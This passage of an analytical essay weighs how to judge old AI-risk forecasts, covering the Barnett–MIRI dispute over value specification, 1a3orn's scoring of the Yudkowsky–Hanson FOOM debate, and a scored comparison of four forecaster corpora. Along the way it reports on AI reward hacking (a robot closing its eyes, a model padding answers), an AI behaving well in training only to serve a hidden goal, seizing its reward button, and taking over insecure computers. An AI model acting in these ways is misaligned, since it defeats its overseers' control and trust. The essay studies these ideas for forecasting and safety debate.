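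Barnett complained, with reason, that all three had answered a claim he had disowned. Soares apologised for making him repeat himself, and Lauro Langosco, another critic of the post, admitted that he had missed the distinction on a first reading. But Barnett had not made the distinction easy to see. He added his clearest paragraph on it after the replies came in, although the original post contained a similar one. A year later he wrote that he had been careless with his language and that replying within MIRI's framing of the problem had been a mistake.

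Yudkowsky also added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, saying that people were misrepresenting the essay and that its example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". He wrote that its point was the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters for what people need to get an AI to want. Anyone opening either page today therefore reads the author's later defence before the original argument. A judge should use the earliest version available and treat the additions as the author's later account of what the author meant.

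Some of the disagreement arises because MIRI's most memorable examples were meant for beginners. Soares explained that he usually started with how fragile human values are because it was the first step for most audiences, and covered other difficulties later. The commenter dsj argued that nobody had called the cauldron example an allegory at the time, and that MIRI's writers had repeatedly said they didn't know how to make a general AI do simple, limited tasks safely. A colleague who had worked on the example with Soares and Yudkowsky replied that they meant it to show how strangely hard it is to formally describe an optimiser that fills a bucket without serious side effects, and never meant it as a test for real machines. The colleague now thought MIRI's "strawberry problem", in which an AI has to make an exact copy of a strawberry, would have been a clearer example.

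Sympathetic readers also took the examples to be about specification. Rational Animations' *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023) is a video version of the 2007 essay, and Yudkowsky approved its slight changes to the text. Rational Animations presented it as the start of a series on "outer alignment", the problem of giving an AI an objective that matches what people want, as distinct from "inner alignment", which is about whether a trained AI actually pursues that objective. Yudkowsky later told Barnett that this distinction was "ahistorical", since someone else had invented it years after the essay. He was right about the date, and approving the script didn't mean approving the "outer alignment" label. But the video shows that a reader didn't have to be hostile to Yudkowsky to read the essay as Barnett did.

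To establish what MIRI told people, someone could collect everything it published before 2020 and compare the introductory talks with the technical papers. They could count how often MIRI's writers said alignment was difficult because human values are hard to specify, and how often they said it was because an AI is hard to make care about those values. Yudkowsky wished that somebody had archived his old conversations in one place, because he thought they would support him. The count wouldn't establish what MIRI's staff privately considered most important, and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who tried to restate their view, thought they had never explained the relevant parts particularly clearly.

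### What the passages mean

Barnett and his critics also disagreed about passages they all accepted as relevant. One question was how good a function had to be to count as a solution. Barnett's standard was the judgement of an ordinary person. The commenter Vaniver thought MIRI had always demanded more, and cited Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Soares similarly said that the hard part was identifying things that would still be worth having after a superintelligence had pursued them as far as it could. He argued that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a typical human was not enough to find them.

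Barnett regarded extrapolated volition as an aspiration, not a minimum. He quoted a later statement in which Yudkowsky said that by calling alignment difficult he meant people weren't on course even to avoid an AI almost certain to kill everyone. Yudkowsky said he wasn't talking about "ideal or perfect goals" or complete certainty of survival. Barnett also asked why Soares had told a story about a broom and a cauldron if the trouble was a lack of superhuman moral judgement. The question is fair, because the broom fails by a standard that any child could apply, and so does the device that throws your mother out of a building. But the Arbital page fits the stricter reading better, because its author asked for the true notion of value "in all its glory". MIRI's texts don't all use the same standard, so a judge has to say which one GPT-4 is supposed to have met.

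Another question was which AI the texts were about. Yudkowsky's reply concerned superintelligences. A commenter called Gallabytes answered that everyone agreed a superintelligence would understand people, and the whole dispute was about earlier systems. Gallabytes believed Yudkowsky had clearly expected AI to grasp human concepts only after it became superintelligent, or very slightly before. Bensinger had already conceded something close to this, writing that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for instance before it could match humans in general science.

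Barnett cited a 2010 comment by Yudkowsky to support Gallabytes. Somebody had written that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and Yudkowsky had replied, "Well said. I shall have to try to remember that tagline." Another reader found from the context that the original writer was discussing how quickly one ability would follow the other, not how to make AI safe. Bensinger objected that failing to predict early progress in language is different from thinking that language was a major part of the alignment problem. He was right, and Barnett had claimed only that the comment gave "some support". Yudkowsky's brief praise for someone else's sentence on another subject is poor evidence of what he believed about alignment.

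In the most precise objection, Langosco said he hadn't seen any MIRI text, including those Barnett cited, that claimed it would be hard to build an AI that understands human values as well as GPT-4 does and answers questions about them as honestly. Barnett replied that MIRI didn't need to have made that exact claim, because it had said specification would be hard, and an honest, knowledgeable model solves much of that problem. Barnett's verdict therefore depends on attributing to MIRI a prediction he inferred from its more general one.

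More reading could settle this if it turned up a pre-2020 passage in which a MIRI writer considered whether an AI weaker than a human could supply a usable function. Yudkowsky implied that no such passage exists when he said that MIRI hadn't foreseen GPT-4 and so hadn't phrased its explanations to guard against later misreadings. If he is right, MIRI made no forecast on this exact point, and the texts support Barnett's claim that MIRI presented specification as a hard problem, but not the claim that it had ruled out anything like GPT-4.

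### Three people as one author

Barnett acknowledged in a footnote that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger each had their own views, but he thought they had said broadly similar things on this subject. The three encouraged readers to group them together by vouching for one another. Bensinger, for example, said he could confirm what the other two had believed because he had worked with them for ten years.

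Still, their replies differ in ways that affect the verdict. Yudkowsky said the division between outer and inner alignment was foreign to his thinking and rejected it, while Soares used both terms to explain where he thought the difficulties lay. Soares estimated that choosing what to aim an AI at, as opposed to being able to aim it at all, was less than 20 per cent of the problem. Barnett gave a figure of 1 per cent in a summary of MIRI's position that he called a caricature. A judge who used Barnett's figure would think that progress on specification couldn't matter much to MIRI, but by Soares's estimate it could remove up to a fifth of the problem.

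Treating the three as one author can also create a contradiction that none of them made. If Yudkowsky wrote that a function returning true value would probably solve the whole problem, and Bensinger says MIRI never thought a function reflecting ordinary human judgement was important, the two statements seem inconsistent when both are attributed to "MIRI". But the two colleagues may have disagreed, or meant functions of different quality. Combining the authors can also hide a change of mind, since Barnett's texts span a decade.

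It is safer to score each person on what they wrote, and to attribute to MIRI only what it published as an organisation. Barnett's argument remains fairly strong under this rule. Soares's talk and paper present specification as difficult, as do Yudkowsky's essay and talk. The case against Bensinger is weaker because it rests on one essay, which was mainly a reply to people who thought a clever AI would automatically do what its makers meant. The technical agenda supports the claim that writing values out by hand is hard, but it presents learning them as more promising.

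### Whether GPT-4 is relevant evidence

Even if everyone agreed that MIRI had called specification hard and that GPT-4 had made it easier, they could still disagree about whether this makes a catastrophe less likely, and old texts can't resolve that disagreement.

Barnett argues that a good function turns a complicated target into a simple one, because programmers then only have to make an AI care about the function's output, rather than about everything humans value. A commenter put this in terms of program length, since a few lines of code that call GPT and ask it what is good now point to something close to human values. Somebody replied that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers would be just as short, and nobody thinks that solves alignment. But the comparison is unfair, as a further reply explained, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing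 of the situation, whereas developers could build a language model into the system and have it assess every decision.

One objection is that although better models make human values easier to point to, they make everything else easier to point to as well. Suppose it takes 1,020 bits to describe the goal people want and 1,000 bits to describe a dangerous one, and that each extra bit halves the chance that training produces a goal. The dangerous goal is then 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. If the AI has already learned a lot about the world, the descriptions might shrink to 50 and 30 bits, but the gap is still 20 bits, so the dangerous goal is still about a million times as likely. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. They show only that a shorter description of human values isn't reassuring unless it has shrunk by more than the descriptions of the alternatives.

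Bensinger gave another reason why an AI might know human values without caring about them. Reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because its predictions fail, but an AI with bad preferences can be just as good at astrophysics. 1a3orn replied that training can penalise bad behaviour as much as factual errors if, for example, half the examples reward a model for treating people well. Bensinger answered that an AI with an unrelated goal might behave well in training because it had worked out that this served its goal, which would leave no bad behaviour for training to correct.

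Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could connect a function to an AI directly, since the function has to exist physically somewhere. If it is a person pressing a button, the AI may discover that drugging the person, or building a robot to seize the button, works better than doing what the person wants. Barnett was more hopeful, because checking work tends to be easier than producing it, and people can use other AI tools to help them check. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Barnett deserved some credit, since people would surely have worried more if GPT-4 had lacked common sense. But GPT-4 had learned to give answers that people approve of, and he expected the gap between approval and real value to matter much more once AI became far more powerful.

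Barnett and Soares tried to find a test. Barnett asked for a task in judging values that humans could do but models still couldn't by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect upcoming models to come up with anything like extrapolated volition on their own, though he warned that this was only loosely connected to the ability he had in mind.

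Since 2023, companies have given much stronger models access to tools and let them carry out long tasks. A judge in 2025 or 2026 could therefore look at what models do, whereas Barnett mostly had to rely on what GPT-4 said. When a model working on its own does what its user meant, and doesn't disturb things the user forgot to mention, that is better evidence for Barnett than a sensible answer about a burning building, because the broom's mistake was in what it did. When a model departs from an instruction even though it can correctly explain what the user wanted, that supports MIRI's distinction between knowing and caring. Such a failure isn't evidence against Barnett, because it doesn't show that specification was hard.

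MIRI's writers have put more weight in their recent work on whether AIs will care about human values. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that training will leave AIs with strange, inhuman drives, which could be catastrophic once the AIs become powerful. Evidence from current models is relevant to that argument, but the argument is about what training makes an AI want, so a judge who scored the book instead of Soares's 2017 talk would hardly be testing what MIRI had said about specifying human values.

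## Judging both sides from one fixed document

In the dispute over value specification, both sides could search a decade of MIRI's writing for passages that helped them. A judge can limit this by choosing one document first and scoring whatever it contains. 1a3orn tried this in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, using only the record of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. The record is about 700 pages long and includes the blog posts from 2008, a transcript of their in-person debate in June 2011, and later pieces such as a long technical report Yudkowsky wrote in 2013.

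### How 1a3orn scored the debate

Nobody could score FOOM itself, so 1a3orn looked for smaller predictions for which strong evidence had appeared since the debate. 1a3orn mostly kept claims that a debater had made more than once, and skimmed parts of the debate that seemed to contain no predictions, such as those on the origin of life. 1a3orn thought missing something important this way was a more likely mistake than badly misjudging a prediction on the list.

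During the debate, Hanson suggested a good standard for scoring predictions. Yudkowsky had posted a list of predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, many of which had failed. Hanson commented that to score them properly, you would want the probability Kurzweil gave each one and someone else's forecasts of the same items for comparison. The debate provides the comparison, but neither man gave many probabilities, so 1a3orn asked whether someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by what happened.

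This is an informal version of a standard way to score forecasts. If someone gave probability *p* to what then happened, their surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. A probability of 50 per cent gives one bit of surprise, and 5 per cent gives about 4.3 bits. The difference between two forecasters' surprises is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it measures how far the event should shift your trust from one to the other. 1a3orn didn't put numbers on the surprises, and would have had to invent most of them.

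### Cyc and brain emulation

1a3orn judged that Yudkowsky was right on two of the five predictions that seemed relatively easy to judge. The clearer of the two was about Cyc, a vast database of hand-entered facts with a program that draws conclusions from them. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, thought AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and he wanted people to type in knowledge until a system had enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson found this plausible and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge.

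Yudkowsky thought that nearly all of this knowledge was fake. His test was to replace every English name in a program with a random symbol and see what the program could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play just as well, while Cyc could perhaps still do some counting and simple logic. Hanson objected that a person whose every word became a random symbol couldn't hold a conversation either. That is a fair criticism, but Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, since no leading AI model needs its database. 1a3orn noted that Cyc still had customers, who could check its reasoning in a way they can't with deep learning, but didn't think this made Hanson's prediction right. By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

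In the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a reader called Algon argued that Cyc should count against Hanson on more than one item. Algon thought Hanson's praise of Cyc showed that, by calling architecture overrated, Hanson had meant that intelligence would take a lot of custom engineering for different skills. On that reading, Hanson's view implied that a simple network with a lot of computing power couldn't work. 1a3orn replied that Hanson's praise was already part of the reason for giving Yudkowsky the point.

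Algon's reading fits other things Hanson said. He predicted that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing, and he dismissed as fantasy the idea that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Language models are strong evidence against both remarks, and 1a3orn scored neither. But Hanson's belief that an AI needs a great deal of knowledge is separate from his belief that people would have to enter it by hand. GPT-4 supports his belief about the need for knowledge while refuting the one about manual entry, so his error about Cyc weakens his wider view but doesn't refute it.

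Yudkowsky earned his other point by expecting AI to arrive before whole-brain emulations (uploads). 1a3orn gave him only a little credit, because Hanson had thought emulations just slightly more likely to come first, and both men admitted great uncertainty about dates.

### Sharing between AIs

The three judgments in Hanson's favor are more directly relevant to FOOM. If AIs can easily pass on what they have learned, one project's advances should spread to the others, and growth is less likely to happen inside a single AI.

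Yudkowsky expected AIs to have trouble sharing concepts. He thought that if two AIs with the same architecture each saw an apple for the first time and formed their own concepts of it, their thoughts would still be "effectively written in a different language". Hanson replied that most technologies start in many forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then converge on a standard one, which makes sharing easier. Most AI developers did converge on one network design, the transformer. 1a3orn added that engineers could attach a language model to a vision model without enormous difficulty, and could merge two versions of an image generator by averaging the numbers inside them.

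Several commenters would have judged this one in Yudkowsky's favor. One was "very surprised" by 1a3orn's verdict, because it seemed almost impossible for two language models to exchange knowledge except by training one on the other's output. Another pointed out that developers mostly retrain their systems and reuse almost nothing, which should astonish anyone who believed Hanson. The commenter cfoster0 replied that averaging also works for language models if they share the early part of their training, and that hobbyists were already transferring abilities from GPT-4 to smaller models by having it write training examples. The first commenter answered that few large models share their early training.

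Yudkowsky had allowed for some of this, writing that AIs built on the same architecture by the same programmers might manage to exchange what they had learned "with a fair amount of work". Averaging two versions of one model is close to the case he conceded, so it is weak evidence against him. Attaching a vision model to a language model is better evidence, because people trained the two separately on different material. In 2023 I would have expected a careful judge to lean towards Hanson here, but not to call it a clear win.

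The prediction about sharing improvements has a similar problem. Yudkowsky argued that changes an AI made to its own code would be hard to transfer to an AI with different code. 1a3orn judged him clearly wrong, because a better transformer helps with speech, text and images alike. One commenter thought this misread Yudkowsky, and argued that the "source code" that matters in a modern AI is the set of learned numbers inside the network, and that an update to one network's numbers is useless to another. Yudkowsky also attached a condition, writing that improvements would "definitely stay put" if rival projects had completely incompatible architectures. Their architectures turned out to be very similar, so a judge can't fairly count that conditional prediction against him, but can fault him for treating the variety of architectures in 2008 as a guide to the future.

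### Computing power

Yudkowsky expected progress to come mostly from better algorithms, and thought even a desktop computer from 1996 might run a human-level mind. Hanson wrote less about this, but he thought AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". 1a3orn considered that a good description of how modern deep learning began. People usually date its start to AlexNet, a 2012 program that recognised images. AlexNet's makers mostly used known techniques, but ran them on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network.

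One commenter asked whether researchers in 2008 would have gotten further with a shipment of modern chips or with the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The commenter chose the paper, since the chips aren't much use until somebody invents the right algorithm. 1a3orn would probably have chosen the paper too, but asked what important AI had ever worked without a lot of computing power. The commenter answered that the real shortage had been researchers' time. That may be true, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's claim about desktops.

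Another commenter compared how much algorithms and computation had contributed to progress between 2012 and 2020. Better algorithms had improved efficiency 44-fold by one measure, while the computation used in a training run had grown more than 10,000-fold. If the gains multiply, algorithms supplied at most ln 44 / ln 440,000, or about 29 per cent, of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. A reply objected that the 44-fold gain was specific to one measure and didn't reflect a general improvement in software, so even 29 per cent may be too high.

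The trained language models that could run on a laptop in 2023 were much worse than GPT-4 and couldn't keep learning. Someone else wanted to give Yudkowsky partial credit for them, but he had meant a mind about as capable as a person's. This is the most secure of the three calls for Hanson.

### The predictions that 1a3orn found hard to call

1a3orn did not decide whether AI would need the knowledge that humans have built up. AlphaGo Zero seemed to support Yudkowsky's view, while GPT-4 seemed to support Hanson's. Hanson had replied that AlphaGo Zero was a narrow tool of a kind his view had always allowed for. 1a3orn added that DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a more complicated game, had first needed to learn from games played by humans. One commenter would have decided the question in Hanson's favour because the most useful systems relied so heavily on imitating people.

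Another item shows why a fixed document helps. In his later discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky recalled arguing against Hanson that general ability didn't need a separate part for each skill, since humans design cars without a "Car Design Cortex". He thought GPT-3 had supported his argument even more strongly than he expected. 1a3orn searched the record for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. Yudkowsky had written that a human-level AI could learn many different jobs, but that is a claim about its breadth, not the simplicity of its design. He may have made the argument somewhere else. A judge working from memory would probably have credited him with it anyway.

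The closest thing 1a3orn found was a disagreement about how many insights separated the AI of the day from human-level AI. Yudkowsky thought it was about ten deep insights, or perhaps only one or two. Hanson thought it was thousands of small ones. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked documents in 1968. Engelbart planned to use better tools to build still better tools, but his team lost most of its funding within a few years and did not come close to taking over the world.

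1a3orn leaned towards Hanson, partly because Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. A commenter disagreed, saying that the main difference was more computing power and that each new GPT model had needed at most two real insights. 1a3orn then listed several things the debaters might have meant. Hanson looked right if the question was whether many people in different places would contribute, but Yudkowsky looked right if it was whether the finished AI would have an elegant design.

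### Adding up the calls

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, but accepted that other judges could reasonably say anything from "about the same" to "much better". Giving Cyc a lot of weight could make the two men equal, though 1a3orn thought computing power should count somewhat more.

A simple count gives Hanson three predictions and Yudkowsky two, but two of Hanson's are nearly the same. Suppose Yudkowsky had given a 20 per cent chance that AIs would easily share what they learned, and the same chance that they would easily share improvements. If we score the two outcomes separately, each surprises him by 2.3 bits, for a total of 4.6. But someone who learned that the first had happened would expect the second. If Yudkowsky would then have raised his estimate for the second to 80 per cent, it adds only 0.3 bits, and the total is 2.6. Counting the pair as one prediction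 gives Hanson and Yudkowsky two each.

The size of each surprise matters too. Suppose Hanson gave AI a 45 per cent chance of arriving before emulations and Yudkowsky gave it 80 per cent. If AI does come first, Yudkowsky gains 0.8 bits on Hanson. Suppose also that Yudkowsky gave a 5 per cent chance that progress would depend on huge amounts of computing power, and Hanson gave it 60 per cent. If it does, Hanson gains 3.6 bits, more than four times as much. Nobody can recover the real figures from the book.

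Commenters who read the same pages also chose different items. One saw only two clear results, with Yudkowsky ahead on how soon AI would arrive and how general its architecture would be, and Hanson ahead on computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. Another reread parts of the debate and thought Yudkowsky largely came off better, despite his dismissal of large neural networks. A third believed that language models were a dead end, and so judged in Hanson's favor on Cyc and in Yudkowsky's on sharing and computing power. Those judgments follow from the premise that such models can't reason, but that premise now looks badly wrong.

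A later reviewer of the post suspected that much of the debate was closer to astrology than forecasting, because people still disagreed about which predictions had come true. That is a reasonable complaint about the argument over insights, but it seems too harsh on the exchange about Cyc, where Hanson and Yudkowsky made opposite claims and almost everyone now agrees who was right.

### What a fixed document controls

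1a3orn judged Yudkowsky and Hanson only on the book, which ruled out Yudkowsky's failed 1999 forecast about nanotechnology and anything embarrassing that Hanson wrote elsewhere. The two men were also answering the same questions at about the same time, and each knew the other's arguments. This makes the comparison much fairer than one between a 2008 blog post and a 2018 paper.

A judge who already knows how a debate turned out can still pick a document that favours the side they prefer. 1a3orn had a good reason to choose this document, since Yudkowsky had said that he came off better in it. 1a3orn also dropped a planned section of suggestive passages that weren't quite predictions, to avoid appearing to influence the result.

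Going by the table of contents, Yudkowsky's chapters fill about 410 pages of the book, including about 150 for his 2013 report, and Hanson's fill about 165, although some of those pages contain comments by the other man. Yudkowsky therefore had more opportunities to be right or wrong. 1a3orn reduced this problem by scoring only questions on which both men had taken a position, but Yudkowsky explains his view on computing power at length, while Hanson gives his in a few remarks.

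Using a fixed document also doesn't ensure that its authors represent the two sides. Both men expected machine intelligence to transform the economy, so the debate doesn't test the predictions of capability sceptics. Hanson may not represent the alignment optimists well either, and none of the five clearer items concerns whether AI will be safe. Someone could accept all of 1a3orn's judgements and remain as worried about AI as before. Christiano shared Hanson's expectation of gradual progress, yet he considers an AI takeover a serious risk.

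### The calls in December 2026

AI now does a growing share of the research that improves AI, which was the central subject of the debate. This matters most for the predictions about computing power and sharing improvements.

| Yudkowsky's side of the question | 1a3orn's call in 2023 | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, by a little | Yudkowsky, more clearly |
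| AIs can't easily exchange what they learn | Hanson | Hanson, on stronger evidence |
| Improvements to one AI won't help others much | Hanson | Hanson for published methods, open for secret ones |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Hanson on the past, less clear for the future |
| Human knowledge is unimportant | Too unclear | Still unclear |

The evidence on exchanging knowledge between AIs has moved towards Hanson's view. *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* reports that the standard method of training one model on another's output has shortcomings, but that a modified version worked between nearly all the pretrained models tested. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, one language model passed its internal activity directly to another without any extra training. The models did up to 27 per cent better than when they exchanged messages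 in ordinary language, and used less than a quarter of the computation. Such transfers can fail even when the translated signal closely resembles the receiving model's own activity. But Yudkowsky's view that sharing might stay hard until after an AI took off now looks wrong.

Past evidence on computing power still favours Hanson, but the case for the importance of algorithms has grown stronger. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, better training techniques and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. The 44-fold gain between 2012 and 2020 is only about 1.6 times a year, although it comes from a different task. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the best open model of its time with a tenth of the computation that the next best had needed, helped by three techniques that it described in a paper. The savings support Yudkowsky's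 view that clever ideas are valuable, and the publication of the techniques supports Hanson's view that such ideas spread easily.

Hardware still matters, though. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate comes from chip sales and an index of how well chips run AI models, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure improvements in algorithms.

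Yudkowsky's prediction that algorithms would dominate was partly about an intelligence explosion, in which AIs find the improvements themselves. Evidence from 2012 to 2020 couldn't test that part. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) proposes a measurement that could help. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which AI agents and human researchers achieve the same improvement, and beyond it humans are better value. METR illustrated this with a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A steady rise in the horizon across many companies would look like the world Hanson described, while a sudden jump at one company would look more like Yudkowsky's. The budget includes the computing cost of experiments, so even the search for better algorithms depends partly on hardware.

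Opinions about speed may be shifting as well. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reported that Christiano now puts the chance of a slow rise, as measured by his four-year doubling, at only 40 per cent, down from about two in three. This report is second-hand and concerns only speed, and a whole economy could double in a year without any single AI getting far ahead.

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what would decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Hanson listed conditions that affect this gap and argued that leaks of information and shared standards would keep it small. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Recursivity has risen because AI companies now use their models to build the next ones. Their similar architectures make ideas easier to copy, but they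 can keep their best methods secret. The 2023 judgment on sharing improvements relied mainly on published methods, so it could still change if the most valuable discoveries come from AIs working inside one company.

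## How the choice of texts reverses the verdict

In 1a3orn's comparison, Hanson did slightly better than Yudkowsky. Christiano might have beaten both, because like Hanson he expected gradual progress, and he had also warned about a problem that AI developers now run into regularly. Someone might therefore be able to decide whether the pessimists win by choosing either Christiano or Yudkowsky to represent them.

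A worked comparison of two pessimist and two optimist corpora, all from before 2020, shows roughly how much such choices matter. Each corpus gets a score on each of four questions: how suddenly AI would improve, how much computing power would matter, whether machines would master language before they became superintelligent, and whether trained systems would game or defy their instructions. The scores are illustrative. A careful reader could dispute several of them, and the totals are no more reliable than the scores.

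### The four corpora

The first pessimist corpus is Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate, mainly *Hard Takeoff*. The second consists of two posts by Christiano, *Takeoff speeds* (2018) and *What failure looks like* (2019), and the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which he co-wrote with Amodei, Olah and others.

On the other side, Marcus's 2018 paper represents the capability sceptics, and Hanson's posts in the 2008 debate represent people who expected gradual change.

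Both optimist corpora could include more authors. Andrew Ng, a prominent deep-learning researcher, is a popular choice because he said in 2015 that he worried about evil AI as little as about overpopulation on Mars. But he would fit poorly with Marcus, who criticized him for excessive faith in deep learning after Ng wrote that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. The roboticist Rodney Brooks would fit better, and in 2018 he published predictions with dates attached, which are easier to score than Marcus's hedged warnings. Eric Drexler could join Hanson, since his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single agent. The scores below cover only Marcus and Hanson, and adding any of these three could change the results.

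### How suddenly AI would improve

Yudkowsky expected AI either to stall or to leap, or "flatline or FOOM", as he put it in the comments under *Hard Takeoff*. An AI would have to pass through a narrow "keyhole" between the two to improve at a pace people could follow. One reader objected that he had given up on numerical forecasts and so couldn't rule out a takeoff lasting six months. Yudkowsky answered that predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is a different problem from estimating the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit Earth. His answer is fair, and it means a judge can score the claim even though it contains no numbers.

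Yudkowsky expected the real leap to come when an AI understood AI well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. AI now does a growing share of AI research, yet companies still release one somewhat better model after another. This gradual progress counts against Yudkowsky so far, but only provisionally, because the leap could still come.

Christiano argued that somebody would build a very powerful AI before anyone built an incredibly powerful one. He didn't expect economic growth to jump from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without passing through 30 per cent. The gradual rise in AI's power that he predicted fits what has happened since. His economic forecast can't be judged yet, because world output is growing by only a few per cent a year.

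People easily misread this view because Christiano called it "slow takeoff". He meant that AI would start to transform the world sooner, well before superintelligence. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people will predictably think the phrase means advanced AI is a long way off. A judge who made this mistake would think Christiano had predicted little progress, and would mark him wrong for it.

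Hanson gets a point here too. In the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he imagined a company called UberTool that privately improves its own tools until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He couldn't recall a small team ever suddenly gaining power this way, and he doubted that even traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Marcus loses a point for suggesting that deep learning might be near a wall, though he hedged with "may well be".

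### Computing power

In 2008 Yudkowsky believed that computing hardware was far ahead of AI theory. He suspected that a midsize computer cluster, correctly programmed, could do high-grade thinking much faster than a person. He also thought bad software would gain little from extra hardware, and he wouldn't have feared Cyc on a computer the size of the Moon. Since then, AI companies have needed enormous numbers of chips to train their leading models, so he loses a point.

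Another passage in the same essay makes that score look harsh. Yudkowsky imagined a slowly self-improving AI that takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. With 10,000 times as much computing power, it might improve only ten times as fast, but he thought that could be enough to set off the leap, just as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction. A judge who quoted this passage instead of the one about the midsize cluster would conclude that Yudkowsky had understood the importance of hardware.

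Marcus is also hard to score. He credited growth in computing power and data with helping to make deep learning practical, and conceded that with infinite amounts of both there might be little need for anything else. But he doubted that bigger networks would overcome the technique's main weakness. In 1997 he had trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even ones. They failed when he tested them on odd numbers, returning 14 for 15, for example. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had never seen a 1 in the last digit, and adding units and layers didn't help. He was right about the past but seems to have been too gloomy about what larger networks could do.

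Hanson gets a point for his remark that AI succeeded when cheap hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously. The texts by Christiano and by Amodei and colleagues contain no forecast about computing power, so their cell stays empty.

### Language before superintelligence

Machines now handle language fluently, although nobody has built a superintelligence. Marcus never discussed which would come first, but he doubted that deep learning was suited to language. He called deep learning "a square peg slammed into a round hole" for understanding open-ended text. One difficulty he gave was telling "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary". Another was explaining how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, because he thought no training set would contain that advice.

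Marcus also considered systems that learn without human labels, for instance by predicting the next frame of a film. Language models learn in a similar way, by predicting the next word. He thought such methods were useful but didn't expect them to solve the problems he had listed.

In January 2020, just after the cut-off for these corpora, Marcus published a list of simple prompts that had defeated GPT-2. One asked for the total after someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another, and GPT-2 answered five. In *My Bet*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger tried nine of the failed prompts on a later version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. He also tried similar questions, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. Marcus had meanwhile published failures by the original GPT-3, and the later version scored 4.5 out of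 6 on a sample of those. The blogger accepted that Marcus might still be right that such models lack some essential part of intelligence, but thought he had chosen poor examples of it, since a larger model of the same kind could handle most of them.

Hanson also loses a point, for expecting AIs to make use of Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing. The cells for the two pessimist corpora are empty. Christiano named no particular ability, though he expected useful but limited systems to come first. A sympathetic reader might credit him because language models fit that description, but the reader would be supplying the specific prediction.

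### Gaming the objective

Developers often train an AI by giving it a numerical reward for doing well. "Reward hacking" means finding a way to collect the reward without doing the task. Amodei and colleagues illustrated this with an imaginary cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it is rewarded for using bleach, because cleaner offices use more of it, it can pour the bleach down the drain. They also mentioned a real case in which an evolutionary program, asked to design a circuit that kept time, produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

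They argued that these failures had general causes and were not just careless mistakes by individual designers. They believed the problem was "likely to become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says reward hacking is now "a practical daily issue". One of its examples is a language model that learns to write long explanations because the system scoring its answers gives longer ones higher scores even when they are no better. This is good evidence that the problem is common, but not of how much more common it has become.

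In *What failure looks like*, Christiano took the idea much further. He feared that companies and governments would use AI to pursue whatever was easy to measure, such as reported crime instead of actual crime, until people lost control over where society was going. He also thought training might produce systems that sought influence and behaved well only while that served them. Nobody can yet score most of these predictions, and everyday reward hacking doesn't show that they were right. The credit for predicting reward hacking therefore depends on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

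Marcus's cell is empty because his warning that deep-learning systems were "easily fooled" concerned errors such as mistaking a defaced stop sign for a speed limit sign, not systems gaming their instructions. Hanson's cell is empty too. Yudkowsky's is empty because his side of the FOOM debate was about how far and how fast an AI would improve. His 2007 essay about wishes is closer to the subject, but it isn't in this corpus.

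### The scores

A corpus gets +1 if its authors' expectations fit events so far, −1 if they don't, and 0 if the result is mixed. Empty cells add nothing.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano, with Amodei and colleagues | Marcus | Hanson | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How suddenly would AI improve? | It would stall or leap: −1 | Step by step: +1 | It might hit a wall: −1 | Step by step: +1 | Step by step so far |
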